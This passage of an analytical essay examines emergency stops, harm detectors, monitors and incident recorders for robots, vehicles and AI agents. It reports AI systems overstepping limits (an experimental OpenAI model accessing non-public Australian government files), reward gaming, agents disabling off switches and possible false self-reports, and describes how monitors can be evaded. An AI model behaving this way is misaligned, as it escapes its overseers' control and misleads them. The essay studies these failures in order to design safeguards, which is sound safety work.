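All these responses begin after some damage has occurred. Arnold and Scheutz see this as the main weakness of an emergency stop. They were responding to proposals for a "big red button". The designers of the button feared that a learning system might start to treat interruption as a loss of reward and prevent people from switching it off. In one proposal, pressing the button would secretly move the system into a simulated world, where it would keep acting but could no longer affect anything real.

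Arnold and Scheutz accept for the sake of argument that such a button would work, but they object that the proposals don't explain how anyone would know when to press it. If people wait for the system to misbehave, some damage will occur before they press it. Pressing it earlier requires detecting the problem earlier, and most of the protection then comes from that detection.

Their alternative is an "ethical core", a layer of software that runs beneath the system and tests it repeatedly:

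1. At random intervals, the core copies the system into a simulator that at first matches its real surroundings.
2. The original keeps working, so it can still respond to events in the real world.
3. The simulator gives the copy an ethically difficult situation for which the core already has a correct answer.
4. If the copy responds correctly, the core shuts it down and the original continues.
5. If the copy responds wrongly, the core stops both. A small separate program brings the original into an orderly state, for example by saving files, before the power goes off.

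The system must not be able to tell the test from reality, or it might behave well only during tests. In one example, a rescue robot is supposed to report the locations of as many wounded people as possible. It learns that it can improve its score by wounding healthy people and reporting them. The core could catch this in the simulator before the robot injured anybody.

Arnold and Scheutz present a design without test results. They acknowledge that passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour, that the simulated situations must resemble the ones the system will face, and that the design does not yet deal with harm that builds up slowly or involves several systems. They would prefer systems with explicit rules that people can verify, and offer their design for cases where nobody has full access to a system's workings.

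The Cruise crash shows how much simulation tests depend on which situations engineers choose. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations to find out when the error could happen again. Simulation was evidently useful once engineers knew what to look for. Before the crash, they might never have included a pedestrian thrown from another lane, since staff still called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" after it had happened. The simulator would also have had to reproduce the laser sensors' poor view of the area close to the bumper, because the software might have passed the test with perfect sensor data.

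The clinic's accident would be easier to catch this way. A test server is cheap, and an obvious test is to include a folder that has an uninformative name but that some program still needs. If a copy of the agent had deleted such a folder in a test at 9:00, the IT company could have withheld the delete tool before the real job at 10:00.

### What is left for a halt

Arnold and Scheutz still want a back-up button, and the Cruise crash shows why one is necessary. A halt could not have prevented the first impact. Exponent calculated that the vehicle could have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the collision. It did not begin until 0.25 seconds before. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the vehicle had accelerated while she was crossing in front of it, which left less time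 to react.

The dragging was different because all of it happened after the vehicle had stopped. At 1.78 seconds, the vehicle could have prevented it by staying where it was, without any prediction about the Nissan or faster brakes. The value of a halt depends on how much harm is still to come. Halting is very useful when a machine has someone underneath it or is deleting one folder after another, but much less so when the damage came from a single completed act, such as sending a confidential email.

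### Who should permit a restart

A halt is supposed to last until someone with authority ends it. The Cruise vehicle's own software ended its first stop based on a wrong judgement about the point of impact, and the same error made moving dangerous. The component that may have caused the harm should therefore not decide when it is safe to continue. If a vehicle may be touching someone, people who can see the scene should decide. The emergency responders used this authority when they asked for the robotaxi to stay still.

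Restarting the rest of a fleet requires a separate decision, because every vehicle may have the same flaw. Cruise kept its other robotaxis running after the crash, and its chief executive called the event extremely rare. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, after a dispute about what Cruise had disclosed, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Zoox suspended its operations for a review after the e-scooter crash, although the rider had only minor injuries. Koopman recommends such a pause after any serious accident. An operator loses money while its fleet is idle, which is a good reason to require an outside body to approve the restart after a severe injury.

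That body would need evidence that the repair works. At a minimum, this means replaying the accident with the new software, and Cruise reported that its vehicle would now stay still. But a replay tests only that one accident. The Zoox crash is a reason to vary the replay, for instance by placing the fallen person beside the vehicle instead of in front. Arnold and Scheutz criticize the button proposals for giving no way to compare the risk of restarting a system with the risk of leaving it stopped. Their simulator could supply some of that evidence while the real system remains stopped.

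The order in which vehicles restart can also matter. In the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular vehicles first. An operator who handles each car's request separately could approve a car that is still blocked. Waymo returned its parked cars to their depots in waves.

At the clinic, the technician can check whether the agent now looks for programs that use a folder before deleting it, but he cannot tell from his desk whether the receptionist has her bookings back. Permission could therefore come in stages. The agent might keep its read-only tools throughout, regain the ability to copy files once the technician has found the cause, and regain the delete tool only after the clinic confirms that the bookings are complete. If the disk fills up in the meantime, the technician can delete files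 himself.

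## The argument that the detector must be inside the system

The Cruise robotaxi stood still for a twentieth of a second before it moved off and dragged the pedestrian, so no remote operator could have kept it there. Accidents like this suggest that a harm detector has to be inside the machine. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. A machine must distinguish harm it causes from harm that merely happens.
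2. Outside observers are often too slow to stop it.
3. The machine has information about its own actions that outside observers lack.
4. Engineers can make an internal detector reliable enough.

A detector can be "inside" the system in two ways. It can share the machine's hardware but stay separate from the component that chooses actions, like Arnold and Scheutz's "ethical core", which runs beneath the system it tests. Or the component that chooses actions can judge them itself, as a language model does when it reviews its own tool calls. Evidence for one arrangement often doesn't support the other.

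### Harm that would have happened anyway

Research on *side effects*, the unintended changes a machine makes while doing its job, shows what goes wrong when a program cannot separate its own effects from everything else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. To discourage damage, they subtracted a penalty from the reward at each step:

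r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for action a in state s, and s_{t+1} is the state that follows. The *baseline* s′ is a state to compare with s_{t+1}, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty rises. With two of the three measures of distance, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A clinic agent trained this way might stop the receptionist from cancelling an appointment, because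 a cancellation also changes the server.

A better baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. In the same way, an agent that rescued the clinic's bookings from a failing disk might then delete them.

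The baseline that avoided both problems was *stepwise inaction*, which asks what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Delayed effects make this harder to calculate. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the vase is still whole when the software compares the two states. By the time it breaks, the vase in the baseline is broken too. The software therefore has to simulate the future from both states, with the agent inactive in each. It has to do the same for the clinic's deletion, because the bookings still worked at 10:01.

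The penalty also has to reflect the size of the damage. A measure based only on whether the baseline is still reachable gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* considers every possible state s and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0}

|S| is the number of states, and R(x; y) runs from 0, if y cannot be reached from x, to 1. If an action makes 3 of 10 previously reachable states impossible to reach, d is 0.3.

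Stepwise inaction combined with relative reachability gave good behaviour in all three tests of side effects. The tests used very small simulated grids, though, and the software had a perfect model of each. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex. They also identify a weakness in the baseline. If a self-driving car on a winding road did nothing, it would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so the penalty for spilling the coffee would be zero. The but-for test has the same kind of problem with preemption.

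These results support the premise that machines need to tell the harm they cause from other harm, at least when they learn from penalties. The results don't show that the detector must be inside the system. Telling them apart requires a list of the agent's actions and a model of its surroundings, and an external program with both could do it just as well.

A monitor may be able to halt a system without distinguishing harm the system caused from harm it didn't. If a monitor suspends the clinic's agent whenever the bookings fail, it will sometimes do so when the agent did not cause the failure, but this only delays the cleaning of a disk. The distinction matters more when stopping is dangerous. A care robot that froze whenever its patient was in distress would be useless in any emergency it had not caused.

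### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated order router. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant to activate the new software activated an abandoned function instead.

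That function had once counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not retest the function. Seven years later, the function turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight's systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw unusually large holdings build up in one account. Their monitoring tool generated no alarms, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to find the fault, Knight's technicians removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there as well.

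An external program could have been fast enough, although human observers were too slow and one of their interventions made the damage worse. The account where the holdings built up had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic stop. The unwanted holdings eventually reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares Knight had bought and shares it had sold without owning. They grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, and at that rate an automatic stop at the limit would have triggered within about a second. The account also held other positions, so a stop this strict might sometimes have halted legitimate trading.

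The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally, and no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check could run inside the router or just outside it. Another part of Knight's order system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

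### Fifty-four days at OpenAI

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website, and the company learned of it in August. OpenAI was training and evaluating the model internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It went beyond the public material when it had difficulty finding the figures.

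Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from a national health institute, then breaks into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
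| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to identify the access and another 29 to report it. The company began looking only after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. Its review covered billions of past runs.

Even then, OpenAI's descriptions of the access differed. In the September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In a later statement, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the material the model retrieved. Both times, it denied that the model had accessed individual patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response.

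This delay is weak evidence that the detector must be inside the system. OpenAI found the access by reviewing past activity, so an external program could probably have examined the same commands on 19 June. It might have acted before the break-in, because the agent had already tried and failed to get around access controls at the health institute. An internal detector would have had the same evidence, but it would also have had to flag as harmful an action the model had just chosen to finish its task.

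OpenAI has since changed its monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Thirty minutes is much shorter than 54 days, but Knight's router would have made about 2.7 million trades in that time. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

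Both cases support the claim that people are often too slow, so the detector needs to be automatic. It has to be on board only when communicating with an outside detector would take too long. In the earlier example of a robot arm, strong contact could pass the detection threshold in 3 milliseconds, and a message to a remote computer and back could easily take longer.

### What an external checker could receive

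An autonomous machine usually does have information that outside observers lack. Much of it could be sent to an external checker:

| Information | Can an external checker receive it? |
|---|---|
| Commands and the replies to them | Yes, the program that runs the commands can copy each one |
| Sensor readings and motor torques | Yes, if the connection is fast enough |
| The expected result of an action | Only if the system states it |
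| A language model's written reasoning | Yes, if the developer makes it available, though it may not reflect how the model chose the action |
| A language model's activations | Yes, for whoever runs the model, but they are hard to interpret |

Expected results are especially useful to an external checker. The clinic's agent could be required to write "no program reads this folder" before it deleted anything. The checker could then look at which programs had recently opened the folder and block the deletion if the statement was false. The military prototype with the "guilt" variable already depends on comparing a prediction with the result, and a program outside the robot could make that comparison.

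A model's activations are the best candidate for information that is hard to use from outside the model. But the experiments with planted concepts showed that the model can't reliably use them either. If reading activations turns out to be valuable, a separate program with direct access to them may do it better than the model does when it answers questions about itself.

There can be good reasons not to export data. The clinic may not want patients' records to leave the building, and the developer may not want to reveal how its model works. A checker on the clinic's server would address the clinic's concern, if the agent had no permission to change it. The developer could run a checker itself and share only its alarms, though the clinic would then have to trust the developer.

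Outside observers also have information that the machine lacks. The receptionist knew that the bookings were gone, and Knight's other software had registered that the orders were complete. To attribute harm to a machine, a detector needs information about both what the machine did and what happened to the people affected. A machine that has the list of its actions is no better placed to do this than an observer who has seen the damage. It is often easier to send an outside checker a copy of the commands than to make sure that every complaint reaches the agent.

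### Shared errors

An internal detector often makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If the clinic's agent mistakenly treats a folder as unused, it will delete the folder and then classify the deletion as harmless for the same reason. At Knight, the stopping mechanism was part of the faulty function, and a single careless change in 2005 left that function unable to stop.

Suppose that an agent makes a harmful mistake in 10 of every 1,000 jobs, and that a detector misses 1 mistake in 10. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the agent's, 1 harmful job in 1,000 goes unnoticed. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from false beliefs that the detector shares, the detector misses all 5 of those and a tenth of the other 5, or 5.5 in total. It might still catch 90% of another system's mistakes in tests.

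Defenders of internal detectors can reply that the detector judges an action later and with more evidence. At 10:30 the agent could read the receptionist's message, which it didn't have at 10:00. Engineers can also give the detector its own sensors, or have a model review an action in a new conversation, which reduced leniency in the experiments on self-attribution. These are good remedies, but each makes the detector more independent of the component that acts, so they support a separate detector on the same machine better than self-judgement.

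### The incentive not to detect

A system that learns from penalties for detected harm can improve its score by detecting less of it. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each job and loses 5 whenever it finds that it has caused harm. An agent that reads the error log after every job and finds harm in one job out of five averages 9 points per job, while one that never reads the log averages 10. Training would favour the agent that doesn't read the log, even though it causes just as much harm.

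The usual reply is to separate the report from the penalty. OpenAI did this in its experiments with "confessions" by rewarding the confession only for honesty. Another option is to penalise concealed harm more than reported harm. If the penalty is 5 points for reported harm and 20 for concealed harm that an outside check finds, concealment has a lower expected penalty only when the check finds less than a quarter of the concealed cases. This could work, but it makes the internal detector's honesty depend on an external detector.

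A detector that never changes in response to rewards has no such incentive. The equations that detect contact in a robot arm are fixed, and so are the rules of the military prototype. But a planner that learns could keep evidence from a fixed detector, for example by avoiding the places the detector's sensors cover.

An agent also has an incentive to prevent the halt, because it cannot finish its job once stopped. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for making states harder to reach disabled the switch, while those penalised for any difference from the baseline left it alone. But penalising every difference can also discourage changes that people want a machine to make.

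### A system that controls its own report

The most serious objection to self-judgement is that a system trying to deceive people may give whatever answer serves the deception when asked whether it has caused harm. More accurate detection would not solve this problem, because the system could recognise the harm perfectly and still report none.

One reply is to take the report out of the system's control. A separate detector on the same machine could read the commands directly and send its alarm over a connection that the acting component cannot write to. This protects the alarm from alteration, but the detector might still fail to recognise disguised harm. Conitzer argues in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that the designers of *tripwires*, which monitor an AI system for dangerous thoughts or actions, may not know what to look for, especially if the system is trying to avoid detection.

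Conitzer's alternative is a system whose main goal is to be shut down. Its designers place it inside two nested *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak enough for any system with dangerous abilities to escape. A shutdown button sits between the two. A system too weak to reach the button works on a secondary goal, such as helping people. A more capable one escapes, presses the button and shuts down. It has no reason to avoid this tripwire, because triggering it achieves its main goal.

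The proposal is hard to apply to harm detection. Conitzer's system shuts down when it becomes too capable, whether or not it has harmed anyone. If detected harm triggered the shutdown instead, a system that wanted to be shut down would have a reason to cause harm. Conitzer also acknowledges that training might not produce exactly the intended goal, and that people might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the safeguard no longer worked.

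### A machine with something to lose

The objections so far treat harm detection as a matter of information and incentives. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that a machine needs something like vulnerability of its own. According to the paper, work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and responding suitably, and has neglected feeling. A machine with only those skills could behave like a sociopath, who may understand other people's distress without being moved by it.

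If this argument is right, moving the detector outside the machine would defeat its purpose, because an external alarm cannot make the machine care about the harm. A machine that cared about people might also avoid harms missing from a detector's list, since no designer can list every way to hurt someone.

But an agent can care about harm and still fail to detect it. The clinic's agent deleted the bookings because it did not know what the folder contained. A more empathetic agent might have checked first, but it would still have needed a way to find out which programs used the folder. A robot might recognise a crushed hand more easily if its own hand could be damaged in a similar way. It is harder to see what a software agent could suffer that resembles a missed medical appointment.

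Vulnerability could also make the incentive problems worse. If detecting harm put the machine in a bad state, it would have a reason to avoid detecting it, and if being halted threatened the machine, it would have a reason to resist. Christov-Moore and colleagues' proposal may justify studying how machines could come to care about people, but not yet giving a machine the final judgement on its own conduct.

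### Independent checkers and outside estimators

Safety engineers often put an independent checker beside a complicated system. The checker is usually much simpler than the system, so engineers can test it more thoroughly, and it can stop the system without relying on the system to shut itself down. Knight needed a checker that compared the router's orders with the company's limits. The clinic could use the small program that monitors the booking service, if that program could suspend the agent's tools.

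Ways to enforce such a stop on software agents already exist. Axios describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft that can halt one request, one agent or an entire company account. It blocks the credentials an agent needs to act, and the company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it.

A simple checker detects only the kinds of harm its designers anticipated. The clinic's checker would not detect the agent copying patients' records into a public folder, because the booking service would still respond. More sophisticated monitors look for a wider range of misconduct, but they can still miss a lot of it. According to Axios, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped Anthropic's monitor in all ten trials.

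An outside estimator of harm is more ambitious. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and colleagues, considers a separate program that keeps a set of theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. For any proposed action x, it can calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm:

P(H | Z, τ*, x) ≤ max over i of [P(i | Z) × P(H | Z, τᵢ, x)] / (δ × P(i*))

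H means that harm occurs, Z is the evidence so far, and τᵢ is theory number i. τ* is the true theory, and P(i*) is the probability the program initially gave it. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the limit fails. The limit works because, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the evidence never lowers the true theory's probability below δ × P(i*). The program can therefore allow for the true theory without identifying it.

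Suppose the estimator at the clinic uses two theories about a folder. It starts with an 80% probability that no program uses the folder, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a 20% probability that a program does, in which case the chance is 90%. The designer sets δ at 0.1 and, to be cautious, uses the smaller starting probability for P(i*), so the divisor is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. At first the dangerous theory contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and dividing by 0.02 gives a limit of 9. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out, and a cautious estimator would block the deletion. If a search of the server then lowers the dangerous theory's probability to 0.05%, the limit falls to about 5%.

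The guaranteed limit can be far above the likely risk. The safer theory, now almost certain, puts the risk at 0.1%, but the limit is 50 times higher. With 1,000 equally likely theories at the start, the divisor would be 0.0001, and a 0.1% risk under a near-certain theory would produce a limit of 10, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be in the set, which nobody can ensure for a server full of unfamiliar software. The estimator assesses actions in advance, so it is a filter rather than a detector. It could prevent the clinic's deletion but would not detect that the bookings had failed.

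A system can combine a separate checker with the agent's own search for the cause. At the clinic, the program that runs the agent's tool calls would copy each one to a checker that the agent could not alter. The checker would suspend the delete tool whenever the booking service failed, without first working out who was responsible. The agent could then use its read-only tools to look for a likely cause among its own actions. Its answer would help the technician find the fault but would not restore the delete tool.

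The agent's own alarm should also be able to trigger a halt. The alarm may be false, but the clinic loses little by stopping for a few minutes to check. If the agent reports that it did not cause the harm, that report should never cancel a halt that the external checker started, because shared errors, penalties and deception all make a false denial more likely.

If the agent and the checker each miss half of all harmful acts, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. If they miss the same acts, using both catches no more than using one. Either one can also stop the agent by mistake, so using both will cause more unnecessary halts than using either alone.

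### Which machines need a detector on board

The argument is strongest for machines that can injure someone faster than an outside computer can respond. It also applies to machines that may lose their connection to that computer, such as a delivery robot in a tunnel. Robot arms and automated vehicles therefore need detection on board. But designers can meet this need while keeping detection separate from the software that plans the machine's movements, as in an arm that detects contact using fixed equations.

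The argument does not apply to most language-model agents, because they can act only through tool calls that another program has to run. A checker can sit between the model and its tools with little delay, and it can record the agent's actions without relying on the agent's account. The same is true of trading systems like Knight's, where every order passes through software that the company controls.

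Household robots controlled by large AI models may be the hardest case. A simple on-board detector can respond to the force if such a robot squeezes someone's arm, but if the robot knocks away an elderly person's cane, recognising the harm requires understanding the scene, which perhaps only the main model can do. The manufacturer could trust that model to judge its own actions, or install a second model with its own camera. The second model would make the robot more expensive, and if the manufacturer trained both models on the same data, both might fail to recognise the harm.

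## What a record of a harmful event must contain

If every detector misses a harm, investigators have only the record to work from. They need it even when a detector works, because an alarm at 10:30 about the clinic's bookings does not explain the deletion at 10:00.

Flight recorders are the model for records of harmful events. According to Winfield and colleagues, early ones stored navigation data, the positions of the aircraft's control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Investigators can compare the last two to tell whether a pilot gave the wrong command or the aircraft failed to carry out the right one. Later recorders added autopilot settings, such as the selected heading and speed, and readings from many more sensors. Modern ones store over 1,000 parameters. *The case for an ethical black box* argues that a similar device will be critical for discovering how and why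 a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one.

### The draft standard for robots

The 2022 draft by Winfield and colleagues covers social robots, which interact directly with people. It sets out three types of record:

| Type | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|
| Robot details (one record) | Robot's name and manufacturer, contact details of a responsible person, recorder's name and version | Robot's version, serial number and operator |
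| Recorder status (one record) | Number of records stored, times of the oldest and newest, position of the next | Manufacturer's own fields |
| Robot data (many records) | Time on the robot's own clock | Demanded and actual position of each motor, battery level, sensor readings, sound clips, camera images, commands, replies, Wi-Fi status, decision code and reason |

Every record also carries a date, a time and a checksum, which is a short code that reveals corrupted data.

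The two motor fields, demanded position and actual position, serve the same purpose as the control and surface readings in an aircraft. If a robot's arm hits someone while its software is commanding it to stop, the two positions will differ, which points to a mechanical fault. If they match, the error is more likely to be in the software's decision or the sensor data it used.

The draft's main weakness is that the fields in the right-hand column are optional, so a recorder could comply without storing any motor positions, sensor readings or decisions. Some flexibility makes sense, because not every robot has a camera, but the standard could require each field whenever the robot has the part that supplies its data. The robot's version should also be compulsory, since a software update can change how the same machine behaves.

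The prototypes recorded less than the draft standard allows. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) describes Winfield's first version, for a small wheeled robot called the e-puck. It logged the robot's two motors, eight infrared sensors, battery level and a decision code, but not its camera or accelerometer. The record of a decision could include a number and a reason. For example, "turn left" could be logged with 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right". Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the team later tested a recorder for another robot, MIRO.

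Timing can matter as much as the choice of fields. By default, the draft stores motor movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds. The Cruise robotaxi paused for a twentieth of a second before it dragged the pedestrian. A recorder sampling every 2 seconds would miss such a short pause 39 times out of 40. Storing an extra record whenever the robot changes its decision would solve this.

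The draft's example also seems to contain a copying error. A user's "Run" command has the same timestamp as a "Halt" command, although the records around the "Run" command are about 11 seconds later. An investigator who sorted the records by time would think the two commands arrived together. The record numbers preserve the real order, which is a good reason to keep them as well as the times.

When the memory is full, the newest record replaces the oldest. The example recorder holds 400 records, which at one every 2 seconds covers a little over 13 minutes. A recorder like this at the clinic would therefore have overwritten its record of the 10:00 deletion before the bookings failed.

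### Crash recorders in cars

A car's event data recorder keeps a few seconds of data in temporary memory and saves them permanently only if a crash triggers it. The table compares the US rules in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) with those in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) from UNECE, the UN body that sets vehicle standards.

| Data | US, current | US, phased in from September 2028 | UN, 2021 text |
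|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, accelerator, brake | Last 5 s, 2 samples per second | Last 20 s, 10 per second | Last 5 s, 2 per second |
| Steering | Same, if the car records it | Same, if the car records it | Last 5 s, 2 per second |
| Change in forward speed during the crash | Up to 0.25 s, 100 per second | Unchanged | Up to 0.25 s, 100 per second |
| Driver's seat belt | Once, 1 s before | Unchanged | Once, 1 s before |
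| Automatic emergency braking status | Not listed | Not listed | Last 5 s, 2 per second |

The longer US recording raises the number of speed samples from about 10 to 200. NHTSA had found that 5-second recordings often missed critical manoeuvres at intersections and before cars left the road. A quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must comply in the first year, and all such vehicles must comply from September 2031. Manufacturers asked for the delay partly because a recorder needs enough reserve power to finish saving the data if a crash cuts the car's power.

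The UN also plans to move to 10 samples per second, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. One proposal for a later version would have recorders store drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before a collision (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*), which makes sense because drowsiness builds up slowly.

UNECE handles optional fields better than the robot standard does. If a car has a working sensor that supplies the required data, the recorder must store that data. If the sensor has failed, the recorder must record that it failed, so investigators can tell a broken sensor from one that detected nothing.

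The same regulation excludes the date, time and location of the crash, as well as sound and video. Instead, the recorder counts how many times someone has switched the car on. If the count was 5,210 at the crash and 5,212 at the download, someone has switched the car on twice since the crash. This count may be enough to match a recording to a crash, but not to compare the recording with the logs of other machines.

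These recorders suit crashes between cars better than an accident like Cruise's. The UN recorder saves data if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, or if the car activates an external system to protect pedestrians. Suppose a 1,700 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, roughly the robotaxi's speed. The impact would slow the car by about 1.2 km/h, and very hard braking would slow it by about another 5 km/h within 0.15 seconds. The total is below the 8 km/h threshold, so without a pedestrian-protection system, the recorder might save nothing. Even if it saved data, its record of the car's forward speed would end a quarter of a second after the impact, long before the dragging began at 1.83 seconds.

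### The record of who was driving

Automated vehicles need another kind of record because a crash recorder may not show whether a person or the software was in control. UN rules call it a *data storage system for automated driving*. It logs when automation switches on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it begins a fallback response such as pulling over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the requirements, it also stores the vehicle's motion and sensor information around the time of a collision. The UN's new regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, makes this system compulsory (UN News, 2026).

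A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In the Cruise crash, that would have covered the restart and all but the last 1.8 seconds of the dragging.

A log entry showing that the robotaxi began to pull over would not explain why it moved. Investigators also needed the software's estimate of the point of impact and the sensor data that showed the estimate was wrong.

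### What an agent's log must hold

Most car crashes happen within seconds of their cause, and a jolt marks the impact. At the clinic, the failure came half an hour after the deletion, and the agent received no signal when it happened. An agent's log therefore has to run continuously, and the operator has to keep it long enough for complaints to arrive. A complaint or a halt could then lock the relevant entries, much as an airbag deployment locks the data in a UN crash recorder.

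*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a model's whole life, from its training data to its daily use. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the problem emerges months later. The bank must then find out which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings it used, and who approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

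Each entry in the format has a number, a time and a type. It identifies the system, the actor, the model, the dataset and the deployment, and has space for details. Hashes and an optional signature help reveal alterations. Human decisions get entries too. The entry for an approval or a waiver of a safety rule records who made the decision, why, what it covers and any conditions.

This format mainly traces changes to a model and its settings. To reconstruct a single action by the clinic's agent, investigators need the following:

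| Item | At the clinic | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version running at 10:00 | Did the developer test this version? |
| Instructions | The operator's standing instructions and the technician's request | Did anyone tell the agent to delete, or not to? |
| Inputs | The folder list and anything else the agent read | What could the agent have known? |
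| Tool calls | The delete command with the full folder path | What did it do? |
| Results | The tool's reply, and the disk before and after | Did the command have any effect? |
| Permissions | The right to delete almost any folder | Who made the deletion possible? |
| Approvals | None | Did a person agree, and to what? |

The recorded result has to include the state of the disk, because a success message alone can be misleading. The record of an approval needs to include what the person saw, because a technician who clicks "yes" to "free 38 GB" has not agreed to delete a particular folder. If one agent starts others, each entry should identify the agent and the instruction that started it.

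To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing descriptive data rather than full text where possible. Their software stores hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of a command is genuine, but nobody can read the command from it, so the operator must also keep the full text somewhere, perhaps with stricter access. At the clinic, even a list of file names could contain patients' names.

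### A sample entry for the clinic

The entry below covers the clinic's accident in the case where the receptionist's message reached the agent. The details are invented. "Tool program" means the software that runs the agent's tool calls.

| Part | Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 10:00:05 | Tool program | Entry 417. Clinic booking server. Maintenance agent, model version 4.2, settings file 118 |
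| Instructions | 10:00:05 | Technician | "Free up disk space on this server." Standing instructions, version 31 |
| Permissions | 10:00:05 | Tool program | Read, move and delete any folder outside the operating system |
| Observed | 10:00:12 | Server | Disk 96% full. Folder /data/vol7 exists, 38 GB, last opened 07:52 |
| Input | 10:00:14 | Tool program | Agent received folder names and sizes, but no dates of use |
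| Approval | 10:00:31 | Tool program | None. Company rules required none |
| Done | 10:00:31 | Tool program | Delete /data/vol7 |
| Result | 10:00:33 | Delete tool | Success |
| Observed | 10:00:34 | Server | /data/vol7 absent, 38 GB freed |
| Done | 10:01–10:31 | Tool program | 13 more deletions, entries 418 to 430 |
| Observed | 10:30:04 | Booking program | Cannot load bookings: /data/vol7 not found |
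| Observed | 10:31:10 | Receptionist | "The bookings are gone" |
| Claimed | 10:31:40 | Agent | "My deletion of /data/vol7 caused the booking failure." Stated confidence: 80%. Evidence cited: delete command, receptionist's message |
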